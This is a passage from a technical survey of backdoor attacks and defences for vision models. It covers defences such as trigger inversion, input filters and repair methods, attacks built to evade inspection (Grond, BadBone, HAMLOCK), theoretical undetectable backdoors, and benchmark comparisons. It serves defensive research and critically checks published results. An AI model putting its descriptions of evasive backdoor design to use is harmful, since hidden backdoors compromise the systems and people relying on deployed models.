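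A defender with several suspect models can also combine them. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, assembled a new network from the layers of two or more models that might all have backdoors. Suppose two linear networks share the pretrained layers W₁ and W₂, and training on poisoned data changed these by ΔW₁ and ΔW₂. If the new network takes its first layer from model i and its second from model j, the backdoor part of its output is approximately

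$$\big(W_2\,\Delta W_1^{\,i} + \Delta W_2^{\,j}\,W_1\big)\,x$$

Swapping layers between two backdoored networks produces a network that contains only half of each backdoor. Li and colleagues proved that, on average, this network is at least as far from the two backdoored ones as a network made by averaging their weights. The proof covers two-layer linear networks, and for deep ones they rely on rules of thumb and an automated search. The defender also needs a second model with the same architecture for a related task, which is easy to find for photographs but may not be for radar.

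### Keeping the backdoor out during training

A defender who trains the model can try to stop it from learning the backdoor. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) relies on networks fitting poisoned images faster than clean ones. Early in training, the defender sets aside the small share of images with the lowest loss. Later, the defender trains normally on the rest but adjusts the network to increase its loss on the images set aside. The method fails if the wrong images are set aside, as happened with Narcissus.

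Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, used the same difference in speed without sorting the images. Their method, Trapping and Removing, needs no clean data. It adds a small side branch from the input to the classifier, parallel to the main network. In early training under five attacks, this branch had a higher ASR and a lower clean accuracy than the main network, because its few layers could learn a repeated trigger but could not tell birds from planes. The defender deletes the branch after training, which should remove the backdoor.

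The difficulty is to keep the main network from learning the backdoor too. During training, the model's prediction is a weighted average of the two branches' predictions, and the main network's weight is

$$w_{\text{main}} = \frac{E_{\text{main}}}{E_{\text{main}} + E_{\text{side}}}$$

where E is the entropy of a branch's prediction, the measure of indecision that STRIP also uses. If the side branch is nearly certain about an image (entropy 0.1) and the main network is undecided (1.9), the main network gets a weight of 0.95. This lets it learn the clean images that the side branch has already picked up, but it also exposes it to the poisoned ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues therefore added penalties that push the two branches' features and predictions apart. Another penalty keeps each branch away from the class averages that the other formed in the previous pass through the data.

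They tested the method against ten attacks on four datasets and report that it outperformed ten other defences. The method assumes that the attacker can alter the data but not the training, and that the backdoor is easier to learn than the real task. Adap-Blend would be a demanding test of the second assumption.

### Searching beyond the pixels

Later inversion methods keep the kind of search that Neural Cleanse introduced but no longer confine it to the pixels.

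FeatureRE, from 2022, places the main constraint in feature space. The defender trains a small network to alter clean images so that the model assigns them to the suspected class. The altered images must stay close to the originals and have nearly the same values as one another in a few dimensions of the model's features. The defender assumes that triggered images share such values even when their pixels differ.

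UNICORN, from 2023, makes the space itself part of the search:

$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot\Delta\big)$$

The function φ converts the image into another representation, the mask m and pattern Δ change it there, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. If φ computes frequencies, a small mask can describe a trigger that changes a few frequencies and therefore every pixel. But a search this flexible can also find ways to fool a clean network, so the defender has to constrain it in other ways.

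BTI-DBF begins with the features that clean images need. The network has a part g that computes features and a part h that classifies them, and the defender looks for a mask m on the features that solves

$$\min_m \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\ell\big(h(m\odot g(x)),\,y\big) \;-\; \ell\big(h((1-m)\odot g(x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The features that m keeps are enough to classify clean images. The others are useless for that task, and a backdoor is more likely to depend on them. The defender then trains a generator to alter images so that the useful features stay the same and the others change as much as possible. The altered images stand in for triggered ones, and the defender fine-tunes the model on them with correct labels. Unlike Neural Cleanse, this procedure does not require a separate search for every class.

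BTI-DBF doesn't always find the real trigger. Chen, Shao and colleagues ran it on two CIFAR-10 models while developing REFINE. It reproduced the BadNets patch well enough to clean the images, but for the Blended overlay it produced quite a different pattern, and cleaning failed. They warn that a search may settle on a pseudo-trigger, a pattern that fools the network for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Cleaning images based on such a pattern can damage their ordinary features and leave the real trigger in place.

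### Testing a model without data or a trigger

MM-BD does not reconstruct a trigger, so it has no need to assume what one looks like. It relies on a side effect of poisoning: a network that has learned to give the target class whatever else the image shows tends to raise that class's score far above all others. For each class t, the defender searches for the input that gives the largest lead, or margin:

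$$s_t = \max_{x}\Big[z_t(x) - \max_{j\neq t} z_j(x)\Big]$$

Here z_j(x) is the network's raw score for class j. The search can start from random noise, and the resulting input does not have to resemble a photograph. The defender then fits a probability distribution to all the class margins except the largest and calculates how likely the largest would be by chance.

The method needs no clean images, which makes it attractive for sensors with few public datasets. Researchers have also tried it on spiking networks. But it needs enough classes to establish what a normal margin is. If a detector distinguishes only pedestrians, cars and cyclists, each class's margin can be compared with only two others. A class could also have an unusually large margin without a backdoor, for example because it has many more training images than the rest.

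### Filters that rescale, remap or rebuild the input

Some users cannot change or inspect the model, and for them only the inputs and outputs are available. SCALE-UP, from 2023, needs nothing more than predicted labels. It multiplies every pixel value by several whole numbers, cuts off anything above the maximum, and counts how often the prediction stays the same:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}\mathbf{1}\big[f(\min(n\,x,\,1)) = f(x)\big]$$

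The filter multiplies an image's pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by each number in a set S. The score is the fraction of multiplications that leave the network's prediction unchanged, so a prediction that stays the same in four of five scores 0.8. The filter rejects images that score above a chosen threshold. An ordinary photograph soon turns white and the prediction changes, while predictions on triggered images tend to stay the same. With a black-and-white patch, this happens because black pixels stay at 0 and white ones at 1, so the patch is unchanged while the rest of the picture turns white.

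By the same arithmetic, the filter could fail on event-camera data. If a system converts that data into frames that contain only zeros and ones, multiplying the values and cutting them off changes nothing, so every input, clean or not, would score 1.

REFINE transforms the inputs far more drastically. Chen, Shao and colleagues argue that ordinary cleaning reduces accuracy on clean images because the meaning of each output is fixed. The network must still classify a cleaned picture of a truck as a truck, which limits how much the defender can change. They therefore reassign the outputs first, so that the output for "bird", for example, now stands for "truck". They then train an autoencoder, a network that converts one image into another, to turn every truck into something the model classifies as a bird. This requires a much larger change to the image, which the trigger is less likely to survive.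 The model's weights stay the same, and the clean images used to train the autoencoder need no labels.

Chen, Shao and colleagues support the argument with a bound. If F gives the output probabilities for K classes and x̃ is the transformed version of x, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(x)-F(\tilde x)\rVert_2 \;\le\; 2\alpha\sqrt{K}\;W_1(\mu,\tilde\mu)$$

W₁ measures how far the transformation moves the distribution of features, from μ to μ̃, and α depends on the data. When the right-hand side is small, the model's outputs on triggered images hardly change, and the backdoor survives. Because the bound is only an upper limit, it does not prove that a large movement removes the backdoor. The evidence for that is experimental and, according to Chen, Shao and colleagues, includes tests against an adaptive attacker.

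One filter from 2026 deals with models that have no class labels at all. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *DEFUSE*, studied encoders such as CLIP, which turn an image into a list of numbers that other systems then use for search or classification. A backdoored encoder gives a triggered dog nearly the same numbers as, say, a banana. DEFUSE checks whether the numbers still describe the picture:

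1. Adapt a public image generator so that it produces an image from the suspect encoder's numbers.
2. Pass the incoming image through the encoder and generate a new image from the result.
3. Compare the two images with a second, trusted encoder, and flag the input if their content differs too much.

The defence cannot compare pixels because the encoder discards details such as layout and viewpoint, so even a clean image of a dog comes back as a different-looking dog. The defender does not need to know the trigger, the attack or the training data.

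Chen, Gui and colleagues report that DEFUSE also withstands adaptive attackers who know the entire defence, and they attribute this to the robustness of diffusion models, the type of generator it uses. This is plausible, since the attacker would need numbers that later systems interpret as "banana" and the generator interprets as "dog". However, DEFUSE's designers devised the attacks themselves, and other attackers may find better ones. The method also depends on a generator and a reference encoder trained on huge collections of ordinary images, so a defender working with LiDAR or radar data would need equivalents for those sensors.

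### Backdoors that return after repair

A low ASR shows that the original trigger no longer works. Two papers from 2024 examined whether the backdoor was gone or only dormant.

Zhu, Liang and Wu compared activations inside the repaired model, the original backdoored model and a clean one. They picked out the neurons most involved in the backdoor and measured how similarly two models responded in those neurons to triggered images. Their backdoor existence coefficient averages the following over all N layers:

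$$\rho = \frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{\text{repaired, backdoored}} - S^{(l)}_{\text{clean, backdoored}}}{S^{(l)}_{\text{backdoored, backdoored}} - S^{(l)}_{\text{clean, backdoored}}}$$

S is a similarity score that equals 1 for identical responses. If the repaired model scores 0.8 against the backdoored one and the clean model scores 0.3, the layer contributes (0.8 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.71. A clean model has a coefficient of 0 and the untouched backdoored model a coefficient of 1. Repaired models with an ASR near zero often had high coefficients. The coefficient is a research tool, because a real defender has neither the trigger nor a clean counterpart of the model.

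They then tested whether an attacker could reactivate the backdoor by slightly modifying the trigger, changing no pixel by more than 5% of its range. The table gives average ASRs for seven attacks on CIFAR-10. FT-SAM, SAU and FST are newer fine-tuning methods. The last row is the control, a model that never had a backdoor.

| Repair | Original trigger | Modified trigger, attacker sees the weights | Modified trigger, attacker can only query |
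|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |
| Clean model | – | 85.0% | 57.0% |

A modification that works on 85% of images in a clean model is largely an adversarial example, and by this measure models repaired with I-BAU were no more vulnerable than a model without a backdoor. When attackers could only query the model, three of the five repairs did better than the clean model. The evidence for dormant backdoors is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the attack with access to the weights succeeded 71.0% of the time on repaired models and 39.8% on clean ones.

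Zhu, Liang and Wu tested a simple countermeasure, adding random noise to every query, but did not propose a new repair. They described the attack as failing when the noise was strong, yet at the highest noise level it still succeeded 57% to 75% of the time, and clean accuracy was only 67% to 70%. They also suggested that a repair would be harder to undo if it lowered the existence coefficient as well as the attack success rate, but noted that a defender cannot optimise the coefficient directly.

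Dunnett and colleagues tested IMS against the query-only attack on German traffic signs. The ASR averaged 60.4% over ten combinations of attack and network, compared with 61.1% for FT-SAM and 40.3% for SAU. They write that the ASR for IMS stayed below 50% in half the cases, but their results show this in only four of the ten. The same kind of attack had an ASR of 50.9% on Zhu, Liang and Wu's clean traffic-sign models, so here too a surviving backdoor can explain only part of the effect.

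In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained repaired models, with clean models as a control, for five more passes on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the target label. These triggered images numbered less than 1% of those in the original attack, so fewer than 50 if the attacker had poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10. The clean models did not learn a backdoor from so few examples, but models repaired with ANP and FST regained average attack success rates of about 82% and 85%.

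This is better evidence that part of the backdoor remains in the weights, although the attack requires someone to retrain the model on data that include the trigger, not just a camera and a modified sticker. That could happen if a company repairs a downloaded model and then adapts it with images from an outside source.

Min and colleagues also showed that a lasting repair is possible. When they fine-tuned backdoored models on images with the real trigger and correct labels, the ASR stayed low even after the extra training. To explain the difference, they examined models whose weights lie on the straight line between the backdoored weights and the repaired ones. Ordinary repairs leave the model close to the region where the backdoor works, and a little training takes it back there. Repair with the real trigger moves the model further from that region.

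A real defender does not have the trigger, so Path-Aware Minimization, the repair that Min and colleagues propose, uses reconstructed triggers. At each step, it interpolates between the repaired and backdoored weights, computes the correction that the interpolated model would need, and applies that correction to the repaired model. This moves the repaired model further from the backdoored one. They report that the ASR stayed low after the extra training in a range of settings and that clean accuracy remained good. The method still depends on trigger inversion, and a pseudo-trigger could misdirect the repair.

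## Backdoors built to pass model inspection, 2022–2026

Pruning and fine-tuning can remove a backdoor without knowledge of its trigger because the backdoor usually depends on a few neurons that stand out from the rest. An attacker who supplies the finished model can get around this by training the model so that no neurons stand out, or by leaving the backdoor incomplete so that it doesn't work until the user adapts the model or runs it on a particular chip.

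### Neurons that stand out

Xu, Koffas and colleagues tested twelve attacks against seventeen defences, mostly on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. To locate the prominent neurons that even the stealthy attacks left, they measured every channel's trigger-activated change (TAC), the average difference that the trigger makes to the channel's output:

$$\text{TAC}_k = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert f_k(x_i) - f_k(T(x_i))\big\rVert_2$$

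Here f_k(x) is the output of channel k for a clean image x, and T(x) is the same image with the trigger. For ten of the attacks, deleting the highest-scoring channels removed the backdoor and left clean accuracy high.

A real defender cannot compute TAC without the trigger, but repair methods look for similar channels by other means. CLP, which needs no data, removes the channels that could most amplify a small change in their input. RNP makes the network unlearn clean images and then recover, which exposes neurons that the clean task does not use. FT-SAM fine-tunes the network in a way that shrinks unusually large weights. The table gives the ASR after each of nine repair methods, with 5% of the training images poisoned.

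| Repair | BadNets | WaNet | Narcissus | Adap-Blend | Grond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 98.0% |
| Fine-Pruning | 71.7% | 4.6% | 96.5% | 95.5% | 99.7% |
| ANP | 1.1% | 0.5% | 49.2% | 67.7% | 94.0% |
| CLP | 49.0% | 2.1% | 97.8% | 99.6% | 87.9% |
| RNP | 13.8% | 3.2% | 94.6% | 1.6% | 85.2% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.0% | 1.0% | 92.9% | 98.7% | 94.3% |
| FT-SAM | 2.8% | 1.0% | 24.0% | 22.4% | 80.1% |
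| I-BAU | 76.0% | 0.8% | 51.7% | 37.3% | 93.9% |
| FST | 13.1% | 0.0% | 54.2% | 1.2% | 99.9% |
| BTI-DBF with unlearning | 13.1% | 4.9% | 98.1% | 7.1% | 99.0% |

The plain BadNets patch survived several repairs, but WaNet, whose trigger people rarely notice, survived none. Xu and colleagues suspect that a trigger that barely changes the pixels has to rely on stronger responses inside the network, which are easier to find.

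The poisoning rate may exaggerate the contrast with Grond. At a 5% rate, the attacker poisons 2,500 images, whereas Narcissus needed only 25 in its designers' main test and Adap-Blend used 150. Poisoning fewer images may leave fainter traces in the weights.

### What Grond changes

Xu and colleagues' own attack, Grond, uses a faint trigger that already pushes images towards the target class, so the network has little new to learn. After every pass through the training data, the attacker also runs a pruning-style test and evens out the channels that look suspicious. This spreads the backdoor over many channels that clean images also use. The attacker has to control the whole training run.

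Grond's attack success rate stayed above 80% after each of the nine repairs. With 0.5% of the training images poisoned, it was between 76.9% and 92.7%. Even a defender who had the trigger and used it to prune the network by trigger-activated change (TAC) could not remove the backdoor without lowering accuracy on clean images.

A trigger like this might fool a network that has no backdoor, as an adversarial example does. A comparison by Xu and colleagues suggests that this is not the main effect. They trained one InceptionNeXt model with the evening-out step and one without it. FT-SAM reduced the ASR to 2.4% in the model trained without the step, but only to 92.0% in the model trained with it, so the trigger alone hardly fooled a properly repaired network. CLP failed on both models.

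Grond's lead narrowed on larger photographs. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, its average attack success rate after three repairs was 92.2%, compared with 86.7% for AdvDoor, an older attack that also uses an adversarial pattern as its trigger. The repairs seem to work less well on these larger photographs.

Model detectors also missed most of the 20 Grond models with 5% poisoning. Neural Cleanse flagged five, BTI-DBF flagged three, and FeatureRE and UNICORN flagged none. The UNICORN result is odd because Xu and colleagues also write that it tends to report every class as a target, even in clean models. Presumably they did not count those reports as detections.

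A defender with the training data had more success, but only at one poisoning rate. Confusion training adds randomly labelled clean images to the suspect data, which should destroy every association except the one between trigger and target. At 5% poisoning, it flagged 2,499 of the 2,500 poisoned images and 671 clean ones. At 2.5%, it did worse than random selection, flagging 9% of the poisoned images and 15% of the clean ones.

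### BadBone: dormant until the user adapts the model

Many users start from a large pretrained network, or backbone, and adapt it to their own task. In visual prompt learning, they leave the backbone's weights alone and learn a border of pixels, the prompt, to put around every image. The adapted model is

$$F(x) = h\big(f(g(x))\big)$$

where g adds the prompt, f is the backbone and h translates the backbone's classes into the user's. For example, the output that used to mean one kind of fish might now mean "automobile".

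In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a backbone whose backdoor needs both a prompt and a trigger. The attacker imitates the user's adaptation while planting the backdoor, but the user later learns their own prompt. With a small white square as the trigger, an adapted ResNet-50 had an attack success rate of 98.7% on CIFAR-10. A clean backbone adapted the same way assigned 12.4% of the triggered images to the target class.

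To show that the trigger does nothing by itself, Yang and colleagues added it to ImageNet pictures and ran the backbones without a prompt. The backdoored and clean versions both had an attack success rate of 0.10%. Their error rates on these pictures were identical to two decimal places on all three networks tested, which is hard to believe. The backdoored ResNet-50 misclassified 28.0% of clean ImageNet pictures but reportedly only 24.2% of those with the trigger. A trigger should not make a model more accurate, so the figures for the backdoored models may be wrong.

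The backdoored ResNet-50 scored 72.0% on ImageNet, about four points below the clean one, so a user who knew the published figure might notice the drop and suspect the model. After adaptation to CIFAR-10, however, it scored 91.0%, compared with 51.6% for the clean backbone, because the attacker had already trained it on that task. Most users would see the higher score as a reason to choose the model.

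### Six defences against BadBone

Yang and colleagues tested the defences only on CIFAR-10. They ran the repair methods CLP and D-BR on one model and the other defences on six, a targeted and an untargeted version of each of three networks. Smooth triggers had already defeated Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), which classifies whole models.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Anomaly index between 1.03 and 1.45 for all six models, below the threshold of 2 |
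| ABS | Rated all six models clean |
| MNTD | 98% and 100% of its classifiers flagged the two BiT-M-RN50 models; 2% to 40% flagged the four ResNets |
| NAD | ASR on the targeted ResNet-50 was 99.1%, up from 98.7%; clean accuracy fell from 91.0% to 81.7% |
| CLP | Removed the backdoor; clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
| D-BR | Did not remove the backdoor; clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 13.9% |

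Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to the backdoor being dormant, and Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* likewise reports that the scans took place before activation. This explanation fits NAD, which repaired the backbone with ordinary ImageNet pictures and no prompt, but not the three detectors, which Yang and colleagues ran on the adapted model with the prompt in place. Only the trigger was missing, and Neural Cleanse is designed to search for triggers. The trigger was a square covering just 0.2% of the image, so its size does not explain the failure either, and the cause remains unknown.

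MNTD, one of the two partial successes, flagged both BiT-M-RN50 models, but without a result for a clean BiT-M-RN50, it is unclear whether it detected the backdoor or only an unfamiliar network. CLP, the other partial success, may deserve more credit than Yang and colleagues gave it. They counted it as a failure because clean accuracy dropped to 52.1%, but that is close to the 54.1% scored by a clean ResNet-18 adapted to the same task.

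The attacker must know roughly what the user's task will be, and the user must use the supplier's mapping between classes. When Yang and colleagues planted the backdoor with a different set of similar photographs, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was still 97.6%. With pictures of faces it was 79.3%, but the adapted model's accuracy on clean images was 11.5%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. According to Help Net Security, there is no record of the attack in deployed systems.

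### HAMLOCK: part of the backdoor in the chip

Cars and small devices often run their models on specialised chips that outside companies may design or manufacture. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) considers a malicious manufacturer who alters both the model and the chip. The attacker changes the model so that one to three neurons respond unusually strongly to the trigger, without affecting the predicted class. A small circuit on the chip monitors those neurons and raises the target class's score when they respond. If the manufacturer altered a model that the customer had trained, an inspection before the handover would examine the unaltered model.

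On four image datasets, the altered model alone assigned at most 0.6% of triggered images to the target class. On the altered chip, the attack success rate was 100% for the one-neuron version and 93% to 100% for the three-neuron version. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 2.8 percentage points.

Neural Cleanse and MNTD flagged none of the altered models. Neural Cleanse could not have detected them, because the model alone never gives the wrong class, which leaves no trigger for it to find. But both scans also missed DFBA, a backdoor that sits entirely in the weights, so these results do not show how much the chip helps HAMLOCK evade detection.

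Amgain and colleagues then tested four detectors of triggered inputs. IBD-PSC and TED need access to the model's internals, while STRIP and BBCaL use only its outputs. The table gives the range of AUROC scores, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | HAMLOCK, model alone | HAMLOCK, on the altered chip | DFBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBD-PSC | 0.47–0.50 | not tested | 0.98–1.00 |
| TED | 0.47–0.51 | not tested | 0.89–0.99 |
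| STRIP | 0.47–0.60 | 0.45–0.52 | 0.48–0.63 |
| BBCaL | 0.49–0.58 | 0.37–0.60 | 0.40–0.50 |

The first column is weak evidence of stealth because the model still classifies those triggered images correctly. The results on the altered chip matter more because the trigger changes the model's answer there. STRIP may fail on the altered chip because blending alters the trigger's pixels and the watched neuron stops responding. But STRIP and BBCaL did no better against DFBA. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports that the same tools catch an ordinary backdoor almost every time, but only IBD-PSC and TED do.

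Amgain and colleagues also tried to repair the model with fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, CLP and BEAGLE, which here fine-tuned the model on real triggered images. They write that the attack success rate stayed at 100% throughout. Their results show this for the one-neuron version, but the three-neuron version's rate was between 89.5% and 96.8% on datasets other than MNIST. Retraining on triggered images with correct labels has little effect because the model already classifies them correctly. For the pruning test, they adjusted the one-neuron attack so that its neuron would also activate on clean images. This adapts the attack to the defence, although they describe HAMLOCK as evading defences without adaptation.

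They did not test the chip for tampering. They argued that a test would be very unlikely to find the trigger, and that the circuit is too small to notice among normal manufacturing differences. Using a synthesised design rather than a manufactured chip, they estimated that the circuit added at most 0.1% to the area, but up to 3.4% to the power consumption of the smallest design. It is not known whether an inspector could measure the extra power use.

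Swarup Bhunia, one of HAMLOCK's designers, told Help Net Security that a defence could combine checking the finished chip with monitoring the model's internal behaviour during use. A user could also run a software copy of the model alongside the chip and compare their outputs. The outputs would differ on triggered images, but running the model twice would lose much of the efficiency the chip was meant to provide.

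### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Grond, BadBone and HAMLOCK escaped particular tests, and a better test might catch them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a backdoor could escape every test that runs in a reasonable time. They compared an honestly trained model with one from a malicious trainer, who holds a secret key for flipping the model's answer by slightly changing any input. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the two models apart.

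The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) covers any classifier, including vision networks, but assumes that the defender can only send queries and read answers. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a component that treats part of the input as a signature on the rest and sets the model's output when the signature is valid. Without the key, finding even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original would require forging a signature. This is infeasible if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

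A defender who can read the weights may have a better chance of finding the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature checker. They also proved that any network has an equivalent, one layer deeper, that gradient descent cannot change. Fine-tuning that version would leave the backdoor intact, though a user would surely notice that training had no effect. A basic signature also has to reach the model exactly, and a camera would garble it. Error-correcting codes allow some disturbance, but nobody has shown that such a trigger survives being photographed.

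The second theorem gives the defender everything, including the weights and the training data, but applies to far simpler models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer of cosine units:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The trainer draws the weights g_i at random and leaves them fixed, so training sets only the output weights w_i. A malicious trainer draws the g_i from a slightly different distribution, so that adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by half a period. This reverses the sign of each term and therefore of the model's output. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. A similar result for one layer of random ReLU units relies on a different hardness assumption.

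Vision networks like ResNet-18 have many layers, and gradient descent adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues called the second construction a proof of concept and left open whether such a backdoor could survive gradient descent. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a defender with the weights of an ordinary vision network is helpless. It also doesn't protect an attacker who uses BadNets or Grond, because it covers only backdoors built in this way.

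### When a defender can win

A defender who examines one suspicious input at a time has an easier task than one who has to judge the model as a whole. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, described this task as a game over a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
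2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F that differs from f at x*, and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each half the time, and has to decide which it is.

The random choice in step 2 is essential. An attacker who chose the trigger could make the two cases look identical.

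With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta\big(\text{VC}(F)\,\varepsilon\big)\Big)$$

VC(F) is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. Θ stands for a constant factor. The defender can do well only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

The winning method learns a new function from a small sample of the suspect function's answers, then uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input. Suppose ε is 1 in 10,000 and VC(F) is 10. A sample of about 2,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including one whose answer the attacker altered. The defender repeats the process with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function. With enough repetitions, the proof gives a success rate of about 1 − 3 × 10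 / 2,000, or 98.5%. If VC(F) were 1,000, the same calculation would give a negative number and therefore no guarantee.

This method can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues showed that a fast defence exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. For decision trees of moderate size and uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that the input reaches. A rarely active backdoor has to be in a deep leaf, because a leaf 20 steps down receives about one input in a million. For general circuits of moderate size, no fast defence exists under standard cryptographic assumptions, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so that the defender can't detect its special case.

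These results do not establish how well a defender would do with a trained vision network. If the VC dimension of ResNet-18 is in the millions, like its number of weights, the guarantee applies only to backdoors that alter far fewer than one input in a million. The negative result depends on deliberately scrambled circuits, which ordinary training is not known to produce. The game also draws the trigger from the usual distribution of inputs. A photograph with a white square stuck on it may lie well outside that distribution, which could make it easier to detect than a trigger in the game.

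### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed averaging the model's answers over several copies of each input, each with different random noise added. If the trigger changes the input much less than the noise does, it has little influence on the average. The method keeps the model accurate only if the correct answers change smoothly from one input to the next, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger.

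Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, developed a stronger approach for cases where the correct labels follow a known kind of rule. The defender needs only the model's answers. The standard illustration is a linear function, for which

$$f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r)$$

for every r. To evaluate a suspicious input x, the defender picks r at random and asks the model about x + r and r instead. On a suitable finite domain, each of these queries is uniformly random on its own, even if x contains a trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, and a majority vote over several values of r reduces the error further.

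According to a summary by Christiano and colleagues, the method corrects individual answers for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial, and can produce an entire clean model for functions dominated by strong Fourier components. Recognising objects in photographs is not known to fit any of these classes. Adding a random image to a picture of a stop sign gives a picture with no meaningful label, so the defender cannot use it to work out the right answer.

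## Independent comparisons of defences, 2022–2026

Most of the results so far come from the people who designed the attack or the defence, and they chose their own models, poisoning rates and settings. A fair comparison has to run many defences under the same conditions. BackdoorBench, a public benchmark from 2022, was the first broad attempt at this. It provides common code for attacks and defences, a standard procedure for running them, and a leaderboard.

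Abad and colleagues count 12 defences in the 2022 version of BackdoorBench, tested under a narrow range of assumptions about the attacker. The benchmark now includes 16 attacks. A typical test poisons 10% of CIFAR-10 and trains a PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18. BackdoorBench reports attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy, along with a single rating for each defence that combines the drop in ASR with the loss of clean accuracy. If clean accuracy rises, the rating counts the loss as zero, which later caused a problem.

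### What 183 papers tested

In November 2025, Abad and colleagues examined how the designers of 183 defences had tested them. About 58% had considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that such tests almost never happen, but their own count contradicts this. Only 9 of the 183 papers reported measuring how stealthy the attacks were.

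More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The paper's conclusion says that 73% used only MNIST or CIFAR-10, which is doubtful because most papers used three datasets. The five most common attacks all date from 2021 or earlier.

Many papers also left out basic results. Only about 48% of papers at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences reported clean accuracy, without which a low ASR means little. About 5% reported how long the defence took to run.

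### More than 3,000 experiments

Abad and colleagues then ran 16 of the defences themselves. The paper sometimes gives the number as 15, but its table lists 16 defences in 15 rows, with I-BAU and a detector called BAN sharing one. Members of the same team developed BAN, so the comparison is not fully independent.

The experiments covered MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and one vision transformer (ViT-B/16). The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20% and an unpoisoned control. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its official code. They acknowledge that this probably underestimates several defences, but a user with no triggered images to tune on might well use the defaults too.

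On MNIST, the most effective defences were NAD and PDB, which plants its own harmless backdoor during training. They kept clean accuracy at about 92–99% and reduced the ASR to 10–18%. On CIFAR-100, they reduced the ASR of the simpler triggers to 1% or less, with clean accuracy of 60–70%.

The table compares eight defences on the two harder datasets at a poisoning rate of 5%, with results averaged over attacks and architectures. The first row is calculated from the published results for runs without a defence and covers all poisoning rates, so it is only a rough baseline. Some runs failed, so the averages do not all cover the same experiments.

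| Defence | CIFAR-100: ASR | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: ASR | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 75% | 74% | 71% |
| NAD | 20.5% | 61.8% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| PDB | 22.0% | 62.2% | did not finish | did not finish |
| Trap and Replace | 17.9% | 53.3% | 11.0% | 14.4% |
| I-BAU | 25.9% | 38.6% | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| CBD | 13.2% | 46.4% | 58.9% | 30.5% |
| SCALE-UP | 78.0% | 61.2% | 87.1% | 19.0% |
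| Spectral signatures | 79.6% | 55.0% | 97.7% | 15.5% |
| Metasift | 47.5% | 12.2% | 0.5% | 71.1% |

After NAD was applied on ImageNet-1K, the attack success rate was 50% and clean accuracy was 0.1%, which is what a network scores on 1,000 classes by giving the same answer for every image. About half of the repaired networks had therefore probably collapsed onto the target class, so the 50% probably doesn't mean that the defence partly worked. Poisoning did not cause the collapse, because NAD also left a clean accuracy of 0.1% when there was no attack.

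### Why only Metasift worked on ImageNet-1K

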